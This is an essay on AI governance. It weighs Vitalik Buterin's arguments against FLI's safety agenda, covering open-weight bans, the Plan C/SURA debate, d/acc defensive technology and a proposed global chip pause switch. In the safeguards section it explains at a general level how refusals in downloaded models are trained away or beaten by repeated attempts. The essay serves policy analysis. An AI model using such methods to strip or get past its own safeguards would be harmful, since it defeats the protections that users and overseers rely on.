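In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The framework goes further than the exemption Buterin described, because it gives the government a head start. Anthropic has written that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. An agency that sees such a model a month early can use the time to repair the country's computers or to prepare attacks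 on someone else's. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders cannot easily find out how the government uses its early access.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Export controls limit who may receive a technology but leave the government that imposes them free to use it. This episode fits "authoritarian and fragile" better than anything FLI has proposed, because officials used existing powers without a new vote in Congress, and the restriction ended within three weeks. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in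 Lawfare, argued that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

But it is poor evidence that safety campaigns cause such measures. The same administration had been hostile to the idea of AI safety. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had complained of a "doomer industrial complex". The administration had also tried to block most state laws on AI. If these officials turned to emergency powers because new models frightened them, they would probably have done so even without FLI's advertisements. FLI could even argue that they resorted to emergency powers because there was no proper law to use instead.

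That argument leads to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill from Sanders and Casar. Besides the ban and the pause, it would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A statute is harder to reverse than a Commerce Department order, and Congress would debate it in public. The bill would also give the new department very wide power, especially if officials read the list of precursors broadly. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems that already exist.

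A ban could exempt national security work even if Congress never wrote an exemption, because American courts presume that a law forbidding any "person" to do something does not cover the federal government unless the text shows otherwise. The ban has to name the armed forces and intelligence agencies to bind them, and it also needs someone with the clearance to inspect their work. Without both, the Pentagon could continue a project that the law had banned for everyone else. For someone who fears concentrated power, that would be worse than having several companies compete.

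Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, which his party will control. Trump could still veto such a ban.

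## The warning about built-in safeguards and a single trusted company

The superintelligence bill would give officials new powers openly. Buterin's March post, as quoted by Bitcoinist, describes a slower path to concentrated power. In his reasoning, removable safeguards lead to a ban on open-weight models, and then to one dominant "good-guy" company and a hostile world.

Each step of the argument needs its own evidence, because people can accept one step and reject the next. Buterin, for example, thinks refusals are a weak safeguard but still defends open models.

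### How the safeguards work and how they fail

A developer first trains a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, and the model learns much of what the text contains, including a good deal of biology and chemistry. The developer then trains it further by rewarding helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of dangerous ones. This changes how the model tends to use its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in the weights, so anyone who undoes the refusal training can get access to it.

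A company that keeps its weights private can add other protections, such as separate programs that read every request and answer and block the dangerous ones. It can also close the accounts of people who keep making dangerous requests, and fix a newly found weakness for all customers at once. Publishing the weights removes these protections. People who run a model on their own computers can leave out the blocking programs or train the refusals away, and the developer cannot see what they ask or fix their copies.

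They can also try as often as they like. Suppose each attempt to get past a refusal has a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which reaches 95% after about 300 attempts. A company watching its own servers would probably notice someone making 300 attempts, but nobody is watching a private computer.

Safeguards on DNA synthesis work differently. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Makers of benchtop machines, which print DNA in the customer's laboratory, can build the same comparison into the device. Screening protects people only if nearly all suppliers do it and the software recognises dangerous sequences.

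Researchers at Microsoft and several screening companies tested widely used screening software and found a serious gap, which they reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025). They told the makers before publishing, and after a repair the products caught about 97% of the test sequences most likely to be harmful. Buterin could cite the gap as proof of fragility, but the repair reached the suppliers within months because they run the software themselves and want it to work. A developer cannot repair a downloaded model if its owner does not want the repair.

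Screening's larger weakness is that governments have been slow to require it. In 2024 the United States adopted a framework that required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed screening duties for suppliers in its draft Biotech Act that December. Careful screening adds costs that careless competitors avoid, so the industry is unlikely to solve the problem without a law. Getting that law passed requires lobbying, which is an argument for the kind of political work that Buterin distrusts.

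### Barriers that survive publication

Some safeguards can outlast the release of a model's weights. For example, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering out text about biological threats for some of them, and then tried to undo the safeguard by training the filtered models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

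This is the best evidence against the view that a safeguard in an open-weight model is bound to fail. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and a much larger model might work out some of what the developers had removed. Filtering is less promising against hacking, because a model that can find flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker.

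The usual reply to Buterin is that several imperfect barriers can together stop most people, even if every one of them sometimes fails. How well this works depends on who is trying. Suppose that 95% of would-be attackers are amateurs, who get past any given barrier 10% of the time, and 5% are experts, who get past it 90% of the time. The share who get past one barrier is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14%

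and the share who get past three is

0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.9³ ≈ 3.7%

The two extra barriers cut successful attempts by almost three-quarters. But about 97% of the people who still succeed are experts, and a fourth barrier of the same kind would stop few of them. Cubing the 14% average would give a success rate of 0.3%, which greatly understates the risk.

Safeguards therefore make more sense if the main danger is a large number of angry people with little training than if it is a few well-equipped teams, including the government laboratories Buterin worries about. He is right that refusals in a downloaded model are fragile, but "very fragile" is too harsh for screening and filtered training data. To make his case, he would have to show separately that those measures fail. His narrower claim, that nobody should rely on such barriers alone, holds up well, particularly because a single attempt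 that caused a pandemic could be catastrophic, however many others had failed.

### From weak safeguards to a ban on open models

If AI models' refusals were the only protection against an engineered pandemic, the case for banning models without them would be strong. Buterin mentioned guards in synthesis machines and guards in AI models in the same sentence, but they affect this argument differently. A DNA supplier's screening works whichever model the customer consulted, so better screening makes open models less dangerous and a ban harder to justify. A regulator could also compromise by requiring developers to filter training data before they publish their models.

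FLI's best-known proposals do not ask for a ban on open-weight models. *Policymaking in the Pause*, the recommendations FLI published in April 2023 to accompany its open letter, calls for measures to prevent and track leaks of AI models. FLI thus treated the uncontrolled spread of weights as a danger, but a rule against leaks does not stop a developer from choosing to publish them. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* does not name biological weapons, though its ban on reckless designs covers AI systems that control weapons of mass destruction.

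FLI does want to prevent some models from being built. In Chapter 8 of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued that AGI is not inevitable and set out how governments could prevent it, mainly by limiting the computing power that developers may use. Open-weight developers and closed companies such as OpenAI would all have to stop at the same limit. People who expect AGI to be useful and manageable may find this worse than a ban on open models, but it doesn't give closed companies an advantage.

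Other people have considered restricting releases directly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a list of possible tools for controlling AI that includes limiting the release of open-weight models "with powerful capabilities", protecting weights from theft, and tying models to particular hardware. So the demand Buterin predicted exists, but he has not shown that FLI makes it.

### How large the gap is

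The case for restriction depends partly on how soon people can download models as capable as those the closed companies have built. On 3 December 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a longer gap in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These figures compare public models, so they leave out whatever the closed companies have not released.

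Supporters of restriction can argue that a dangerous ability in a closed model today will be available to anyone by the following summer, permanently and without working refusals. After that month's discoveries in cryptography, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197*, his weekly survey of AI news, that some new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. A company that finds such an ability first can warn people quietly, but if the ability first appears in a downloadable model, attackers get it at the same time as everyone else.

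For hacking, though, a lead of six or seven months gives defenders time to use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers can download an equally good one. Whether that is long enough depends largely on how quickly hospitals, water companies and other slow-moving organisations install updates. A rule that delayed the release of a few especially capable models would give defenders more time. It would interfere with open development much less than a ban, but it would need a regulator who could judge which models to delay.

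A ban by the United States alone would work badly. It would stop American developers from publishing models about six months behind the leaders while Chinese developers kept publishing models about three months behind. Congress could also forbid Americans to use the Chinese models, but criminals would ignore that law and it would not apply to foreigners. An effective ban needs China's agreement, and China has little reason to agree if its companies lead in open models and trail in closed ones.

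Defenders of open models dispute that closed ones are safe. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted a 2026 open letter which warned that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The letter's supporters argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open weights let many researchers look for weaknesses. This argument works better for conventional open-source software, where users want the repaired version and install it. A researcher who finds a weakness in an open-weight model can warn people, but anyone who intends to exploit it will keep the old copy.

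The argument about power is stronger. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, pointed out that training a new version of a leading model can cost billions of dollars, and that universities have almost no access to systems built on their own research. He compared the situation with the early internet, which telecom and computing companies might have closed off. A ban on open weights would leave researchers, small firms and most governments with only the access a few companies chose to sell them.

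Open models may not be able to stay this close by themselves. Some developers use distillation, training a model on another model's output, and the closed companies say Chinese laboratories have done this to their models without permission. Yoav Artzi observed in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that, if this is true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". He also thought Chinese state support probably mattered but was hard to measure. Open models might then fall behind if closed companies kept their best systems for internal use or if Beijing changed its policy. They are a useful check on the closed companies today, but they may be less independent than the three-month gap suggests.

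Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, wrote that he had "a hard time taking seriously" the description of open-weight laboratories as distillation attackers. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he sympathised with them because he thinks open weights help countries defend themselves and avoid depending on a few firms. He is right about the dependence, but this does not answer the biological danger, where a country might gain little from being able to run a model that anyone else can misuse.

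### Plan C and its rival

Cynics explain why safety advocates might favour one company by saying that the companies invented the danger to ban their competitors. Scott Alexander (2026) answered them in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He added that company leaders had issued the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but Buterin had not accused anyone of faking it, and a sincere person who thinks everyone else is careless has a particularly strong reason to want to be in charge.

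Two weeks later, in *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) defended a strategy that looked to Buterin like the one he had warned about. Alexander sorted the plans of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, into two broad kinds. Plan A is a worldwide pause in AI development, preferably lasting decades, while people learn to make AI safe or find ways to extend the pause. Plan C applies if nobody can get that pause in time.

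Under Plan C, companies that care about alignment (making an AI system's aims match human values) try to stay ahead. On the brink of superintelligence, they pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest careless company allows, and use the time and their own very advanced AI to work on safety. Alexander calls this "burning the lead". Just before the careless company catches up, the careful companies release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. He called the plan dangerous and said he could not think of a better one for that situation.

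A made-up example shows how much the plan depends on trust. Suppose one careful laboratory is five months ahead of a careless one, and a second careful laboratory is four months ahead of it. If the leader trusts the second laboratory to pause too, it has five months for safety work when it reaches the brink. If it doesn't, it has one month before the second laboratory overtakes it. Distrust alone takes away four-fifths of the leader's time, since the technology is the same in both cases.

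EconoTimes' version of Plan C includes a worldwide halt, but Alexander's definition and the step-by-step summary near the start of Buterin's essay do not. In the latter two, the rivals keep working, so the careful companies have a deadline. Still, whoever releases the first superintelligence might be able to stop everyone else afterwards, and Alexander's definition does not rule that out.

Alexander was attacking an alternative called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". In his account, it holds that a company worried about alignment must stop even if its rivals go on, its employees should quit even if they work on safety, and a worried country should restrict AI even if other countries will not. He complained that SURA's supporters had no plan in case the race continues anyway. Buterin described SURA more narrowly. In his version, employees who think their company is recklessly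 building something that could end the world should leave at once and explain their concerns to the media and governments.

That difference in definition explains part of the quarrel. A company loses very little of its lead when an engineer resigns, while a country that stops could lose all of it. Buterin also offered worried employees less confrontational alternatives, including work devoted entirely to social benefit, so he was not insisting that SURA was a duty.

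### Buterin's objections

Buterin wrote that he had admired Alexander since his teens, and he built his moral objection from Alexander's essays. In *Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons*, Alexander had argued for "asymmetric weapons", methods that work better for people who are right. Good argument is asymmetric because true claims are easier to support, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone strong enough. Buterin combined this with an old moral rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

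In Buterin's view, Plan C fails that test. Getting ahead is a symmetric weapon, because faster chips and more money help a careless laboratory as much as a careful one. If every laboratory that considered itself careful followed the plan, all of them would speed up. Buterin compared Alexander's plan with a blunt post by an American technology entrepreneur who wanted the United States to dominate. He wrote that the tone was very different, but "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing".

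This comparison is unfair in one respect. Alexander wants a worldwide pause first and would work for one until it became impossible, whereas a nationalist might refuse a pause even if China offered it. But if the pause fails, Buterin's description fits, because Alexander and the nationalist would both want their preferred side to hurry.

His practical objection was that laboratories trying to be careful could end up in an arms race. According to EconoTimes, he argued that each could come to see its competitors' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all of them claimed to be protecting the public. The pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy and encourage each group to trust fewer outsiders. In the example above, this is how the leader would come to have one month instead of five. Secrecy makes the problem worse because a laboratory cannot check whether a competitor has really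 paused.

Buterin had explained years earlier why a small lead might matter so much. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. A simple equation of each kind shows the difference. If ability x grows at a rate kx, a laboratory that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If it grows at a rate kx², because better AI speeds up AI research more and more, then

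x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

With k = 1 and starting abilities of 1.1 and 1, the leader's advantage changes as follows.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's ability divided by follower's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The equation predicts infinite ability shortly afterwards, which is impossible, so it can describe only a limited period. Competitors have little warning during that period, because the gap hardly changes for the first half and then becomes enormous. Someone who believes in such growth has good reason to fear a single company and equally good reason to want a careful company in the lead. This helps explain why Buterin and Alexander are so worried about the same thing but draw opposite conclusions.

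### Alexander's reply

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's answer to Buterin. Alexander repeated that his first choice was a mutual pause including governments, and his second a pause among the most careful companies. He rejected pressing the better side to surrender if both options failed. He wrote that people who hate war do not ask Ukraine to give up fighting, and that people who want nuclear disarmament do not ask one country to disarm while its enemies keep their weapons.

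Ben Pace thought these comparisons left out the main problem, which is that the careful company is also building the dangerous thing. He imagined the Mexican government discovering that drug cartels were arming for a coup, and then that a militia planned to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. A government that had stopped the cartels would be very unlikely to reward the militia.

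Pace's comparison is closer if the careful company's AI is nearly as likely as anyone else's to cause a disaster. Equipping Ukraine's army well does not make it likely to destroy Ukraine. But if the careful company has a much better chance of making its AI safe, Alexander's comparisons are fairer, and stopping would mean giving up something valuable.

A formula makes the disagreement more exact. Let P be the chance of a worldwide pause if the careful company carries on, and A the chance of a good outcome with a pause. Let s be the chance of a good outcome if there is no pause and the careful company finishes first, and r the chance if a careless one does. Suppose that by stopping, the careful company raises the chance of a pause by d but lets the careless one win if the pause fails. Stopping is better when

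d > (1 − P)(s − r) / (A − r)

If P = 20%, A = 90% and r = 30%, a careful company that would succeed half the time should stop only if stopping raises the chance of a pause by about 27 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one company's decision. If it would succeed 35% of the time, an increase of about 7 points is enough. If it is no safer than its rival, any increase is enough. Nobody knows the real values, but the formula shows that s − r matters a great deal, and the careful company is badly placed to judge that difference impartially.

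Geoffrey Irving (2026) also questioned whether the choice was this stark. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, he accused Alexander of attacking a weak version of the case for a unilateral pause. Irving proposed that one company stop its research on making AI more capable, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else stopped. A trial pause gives up some of the company's lead but does not hand the race to a careless rival, so a much smaller chance of starting a worldwide pause could justify it. He also argued that a company may find it easier to pause first than to promise to pause if others do, because keeping that promise would require judging ambiguous evidence about what the others had done.

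Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that Alexander's best argument was the need for a backup plan. But he expected reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans, since public alarm can make a treaty more likely and careful companies more careful. He started from the moral view that people need a very good reason to help build something that might kill everyone, and that the bad behaviour of others is not automatically one.

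The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) supported Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker said this did not affect his views. He argued that safety takes money and time, so a company can invest in it only if it has a lead over its competitors and some market power. If the leaders paused, he argued, the followers would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

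Decker's argument links safety to bans on open models more strongly than Buterin's did in March. Buterin started from safeguards that users can remove. But a company that needs a lead has a reason to oppose open weights even if every safeguard works, because open models help its competitors catch up. If an open-weight model were three months behind and the leading company thought that model's developers were careless, the company would have about three months for safety work, plus whatever time its unreleased progress added. Each extra month of safety work would then seem to depend on slowing open development. Alexander does not have to accept that conclusion, but people who adopt his plan will feel pressure to accept it.

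### Whether the institute supports Plan C

FLI's public position is close to Alexander's Plan A. Its 2023 letter asked for a pause that would include "all key actors", not just one company. FLI's July 2025 AI Safety Index gave its best overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic, the company people most often have in mind when they discuss a safety-minded leader. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. It would be hard for FLI to give these grades and also ask the world to trust Anthropic.

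In October 2025 Tegmark, FLI's president, published *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the discussion site LessWrong. He divided people into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who do not want to race at all. He wrote that the first camp typically considers superintelligence inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first. FLI's call that month for a prohibition put it in the second camp. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a response that quotes the division, calls it counterproductive. It puts international coordination to stop the race first, with aligned superintelligence as a later goal. So some people Tegmark might assign to the first camp would also prefer a pause.

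Aguirre rejects Plan C for a different reason from Buterin's. Buterin fears that a company might control superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone, whereas Aguirre does not think the company would control it. His essay *Control Inversion* states in its subtitle that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, no good-guy company can establish global dominance this way, because it would lose power along with everyone else.

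Buterin's March scenario therefore describes FLI poorly. It does describe a position that some people in AI safety hold as a fallback and that many people inside AI companies have practical reasons to like. FLI could still help produce something similar by accident, if voters it had frightened accepted a law that stopped everyone except one approved laboratory or the government. The declaration's clause against AI monopolies would give FLI's supporters grounds to oppose such a law, but FLI would not write the final text.

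Alexander's argument raises a different problem for FLI. If governments never agree to a prohibition, somebody will probably build superintelligence anyway, and FLI's main demands give little guidance about who should do it or how. FLI can reply that publishing a fallback would weaken its demand for a prohibition, because companies would adopt the fallback and call it responsible. That may be true, but this reasoning is why Alexander worries about arriving at the last minute without a plan.

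### Why the rest of the world might become an enemy

A country that expects one foreign company to gain permanent power over it has reasons to steal the company's work, interfere with its data centres or build a competitor as fast as possible, even if it doesn't think the company is wicked. Buterin compared AI with industrialisation and wrote that people outside Europe learned in the nineteenth century what it meant to face industrialised opponents without industry of their own. A San Francisco laboratory's promise to use its power kindly would not reassure many governments that remember that period.

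The companies could try to reassure them by sharing the benefits. According to EconoTimes, Buterin objected that the leading laboratories' plans for sharing wealth focus on people in their own countries, and that people elsewhere would have no enforceable claim. Foreign customers can also lose access quickly. The Commerce Department's use of export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed them that Washington could interrupt a service they depended on, even if the company wanted to provide it.

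Still, "enemy" is too strong a word for how most countries would likely respond. Many already depend on American cloud companies, Taiwanese chips and foreign medicines, and they complain, sign contracts and look for alternatives. Buterin's prediction is more plausible for China and the few other states that could seriously contest an American lead. Their hostility would also hurt Plan C directly, because stealing the weights could wipe out the lead that the careful companies meant to use for safety work.

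For people who think open weights are too dangerous, Buterin suggested a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights. He had split the key to his SHIB wallet in a similar way. No organisation would have the complete model, so no government or company could quietly copy it, and a holder could presumably stop the model by withdrawing its part. The holders would have to pass calculations to each other over long distances, which would make the model slower. Someone also has to train the model before it can be divided, so the other jurisdictions would need to be present from the beginning or trust the trainer not to have kept a copy.

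## The defensive technology Buterin would fund instead

Buterin's sandbox would let people use a dangerous model without trusting a single owner. He has been looking for such technology since November 2023, when he named the search d/acc. He wrote *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) in response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for faster technological progress of nearly every sort. Buterin agreed that delay causes deaths, but he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed.

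In "d/acc", the "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defence, decentralisation and democracy. The "d" also stands for "differential", which means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin took that last idea from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thanked Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's five directors, among others, for comments on the essay. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* summarised d/acc as a path between unrestrained development and absolute government control.

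### Why defence and decentralisation go together

A technology favours defence if it helps people protect themselves more than it helps others attack them. One measure is how much an attacker has to spend to cancel out each extra dollar of protection. A good lock costs far less than the tools and time needed to break it, while a missile usually costs less than a system that can reliably stop it. Buterin admitted that many technologies are hard to classify. He counted nuclear weapons as favouring attack and nuclear power as neutral.

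His political argument starts with geography. Switzerland has a weak central government and has survived among much stronger neighbours, partly because armies struggle to cross its mountains. The highland peoples of South-East Asia stayed outside the reach of states for similar reasons, whereas people on the open steppes of Eurasia had to conquer or be conquered. Buterin wants technology to provide the kind of protection that mountains do. The comparison is loose, because mountains have also sheltered warlords, but it is plausible that people who can protect themselves have less reason to hand power to a protector.

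Buterin (2025) explained the programme in *d/acc*, a follow-up published that January, by describing what happens when each part is missing. If people spread powerful technology widely but neglect defence, they live with a constant risk of catastrophe, and eventually somebody offers protection and stays in charge permanently. If they slow technology down everywhere, whoever cheats gets ahead. If they build defences that depend on central control, the central authority may itself become the danger. His example was Covid, where government-funded research may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures caused a political backlash. He made much the same complaint about FLI's approach fourteen months later.

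By May 2026, Buterin was also using the term "sanctuary technology" for systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*).

### Clean air and early warning

Buterin's most developed example is defence against pandemics. He imagines buildings that clean their air continuously, cheap devices that detect a virus in a breath or in a room, and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions. Clean air protects against both natural and engineered viruses, even before anyone has noticed an outbreak, and it gives officials no new power over people.

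An invented outbreak shows why even imperfect air cleaning could be enough. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and cleaner air prevents 70% of those infections. The new number is

3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.9

Without the cleaner air, 1,000 cases lead to 3,000, then 9,000, then 27,000. With it, they lead to 900, then 810, then 729, and the outbreak dies out after about 10,000 cases. If the air prevented only 60% of infections, each person would infect 1.2 others and the outbreak would keep growing, but much more slowly. In general, if each person infects R others, an outbreak starts to shrink once more than 1 − 1/R of infections are prevented. That threshold is 67% when R is 3 and 93% when R is about 15, as it usually is for measles among people with no immunity.

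In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) thought a combination of measures could go that far. He guessed that better air would cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these make an 18-fold cut, within his stated range of 10 to 20, and he concluded that even measles could no longer spread. That is true near the top of the range, but with a tenfold cut, measles would still spread among people with no immunity. He also multiplied the three effects as if they were independent, but they overlap. A person who stays at home after a positive test would not have infected anyone in a well-ventilated office anyway.

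Ultraviolet lamps are one of the most promising ways to clean air, but their record is mixed. Hospitals and schools first used them nearly a century ago, shining the light across the upper part of a room, where it could not hurt anyone. According to the 2025 review *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, early studies found that the lamps worked well against measles, but later studies failed to reproduce this. Researchers have since blamed the failures on people infecting one another, presumably in places the lamps did not reach. Lamps that prevent 90% of infections in the rooms that have them would achieve the 70% cut only if those rooms accounted for about 78% of all infections, and many people catch diseases at home.

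A newer kind of lamp produces far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a shorter wavelength that seems to do negligible harm to skin, so it can shine on a whole room while people are in it. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (2024) reports that result for an occupied room. Less virus in the air should mean fewer infections, but the result doesn't show how many fewer. The light also starts chemical reactions that can create ozone and fine particles. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured both while running commercial lamps in a small conference room, in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*. Anyone installing such lamps in millions of rooms would need to be sure that these pollutants don't make the air harmful in a different way.

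Early warning depends on finding viruses that nobody has seen before. The PCR tests used for Covid cannot do this because they detect only known genetic sequences. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of air or sewage can reveal new viruses, but it costs more. Buterin argued that if enough places did this, an attacker could no longer count on infecting most of the world before anyone raised the alarm.

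### Secure computers, privacy and the truth

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most specialists. An attacker usually has the advantage because they need only one flaw, while the defender has to find them all. But a program contains a limited number of flaws, and its developer can search it before anybody else sees it. If developers have bug-finding AI as good as the attackers', they can run it on every new version and release the code only when it finds nothing. For the most important programs, they can go further and use formal verification.

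He limited this prediction to small pieces of code that protect something vital. He expects other software to stay full of bugs, because companies would rather add features than fix flaws, and because a program can match its specification and still do something its users never wanted. His evidence that bug rates are falling was thin, since it was a trend line from a survey he had ChatGPT's research tool compile.

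In September 2026 Buterin disagreed with a prediction that Bitcoin would lose half its value within two years because AI would undermine its security. In a post quoted by Crowdfund Insider, he called himself "quite optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term" but said that the main problem was the transition. The danger comes before defenders catch up, when attackers could break into a hospital that still runs ten-year-old software, for example.

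Secure software is also useless if the chip it runs on has a backdoor. Most people and most governments can't check that a chip contains only the circuits its designer intended. Buterin cited as an early step IRIS, a project that uses infrared light to look at a chip's circuits through the silicon. He would eventually like factories to design important chips so that they can be inspected.

Privacy tools belong on the list because many safety measures need personal information. A map of airborne disease is more useful if thousands of people share readings from their homes, but they may refuse if an insurer or the police could trace the readings to them. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can help. For example, a person could prove that they hold a valid passport from some country without revealing who they are.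 A website could then keep out automated accounts without keeping a file on every visitor.

The last group of tools deals with disputes in which people cannot agree who the attacker is. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, the system on X that attaches corrections to misleading posts. It shows a correction only if users who normally disagree with each other rate it as helpful, so one side cannot win by having more accounts. He also likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast, though he admitted that most have few traders. He would add an AI assistant that runs on the user's own device and warns of scams and manipulation. This is the kind of "pro-epistemics" work he remembered from FLI's 2021 roadmap.

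### What he has paid for

Most of Buterin's spending on biological defence has gone through a fund called Balvi. CryptoRelief returned about $100 million of the Shiba money to him early in 2022, according to CoinGape, and he used it to set up the fund. In doing so, he accepted some of the power over the money that he had tried to give up in 2021.

Balvi's first round of grants included $2.5 million for RaDVaC, a group that develops open-source vaccines. Millionminer (2023) reported that by early 2023 the fund had given over $15 million to more than ten projects in two rounds, and that the largest grant was $5.3 million. Another $15 million then went to research on airborne diseases involving Kimberly Prather, an atmospheric chemist at the University of California, San Diego. Balvi has also paid for work on far-UVC lamps, air filters in India and Sri Lanka, cheap rapid tests, the causes of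 Long Covid, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for signs of epidemics. Balvi requires every project to be open source, which lets anyone check or copy the work but puts off companies that expect to earn their money back from a patent.

The results so far are mostly research and prototypes. The most advanced product seems to be PVX-001, a Covid vaccine that the Indian company PopVax designed with AI. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* reported in March 2026 that the vaccine had passed a production milestone and was heading to clinical trials in Australia. Buterin praised it as d/acc in practice, less than a week after his post about FLI. The vaccine could still fail its trials, and it has taken four years of work on a disease that scientists already understood, far longer than the one-month response he hopes for in a new pandemic.

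The $40 million Buterin mentioned in March is for secure hardware and for systems that improve privacy and computer security, according to CryptoPotato. It probably funds a plan he announced on 30 January 2026, when ForkLog reported that he would work on an open and verifiable "full stack", meaning every layer from the chip to the applications. The sum is large for one donor and not far below FLI's entire spending in 2025, but it is small for chip development, where a single advanced design can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It could produce a simple, trustworthy chip for a phone or a medical device, but not a competitor to the processors that train AI.

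### Liability and a pause button

In his January 2025 essay, Buterin addressed the criticism of d/acc he had found most convincing. Some people in AI safety expected AGI within about three years and superintelligence three years later. If they were right, there wasn't time to install filters in the world's buildings, and speeding up protective work would not be enough without also slowing down dangerous work. Buterin accepted the point and described two kinds of regulation he could support.

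The milder one is liability, which lets people sue over harm that an AI system causes. He preferred to start with the users, because they decide what a system does. Users who might have to pay for the damage will look for a tool that stays under control, and developers will want to sell one. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also make companies liable if they develop AI or offer it as a service. His most unusual suggestion was to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it in a catastrophe. This would give every hospital and power company a financial reason to improve its security, though it would also punish some of the victims.

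FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration places liability mainly on developers and adds criminal penalties for executives. Buterin worried that strict rules on developers would encourage them to keep their models closed and monitor their customers. Both versions of liability are limited because courts act after the harm, and no one would be left to receive damages after human extinction.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way of cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Each industrial AI chip would come with a secure module, and would keep running only if the module received three digital signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. Because the same signatures would work for every chip in the world, the signers could stop all the machines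 or none of them, and could not favour one company or shut down one country. Laptops and phones would be exempt.

This is a very powerful form of central control. Buterin defends it by arguing that the controllers have almost nothing to decide. They have one switch, which also affects their own governments' machines, and they cannot use it to favour one side. A licensing agency with a thousand pages of rules has many more chances to help its friends. An all-or-nothing switch also answers his complaint about military exemptions better than an ordinary law does, because an army that bought standard chips would lose them along with everyone else.

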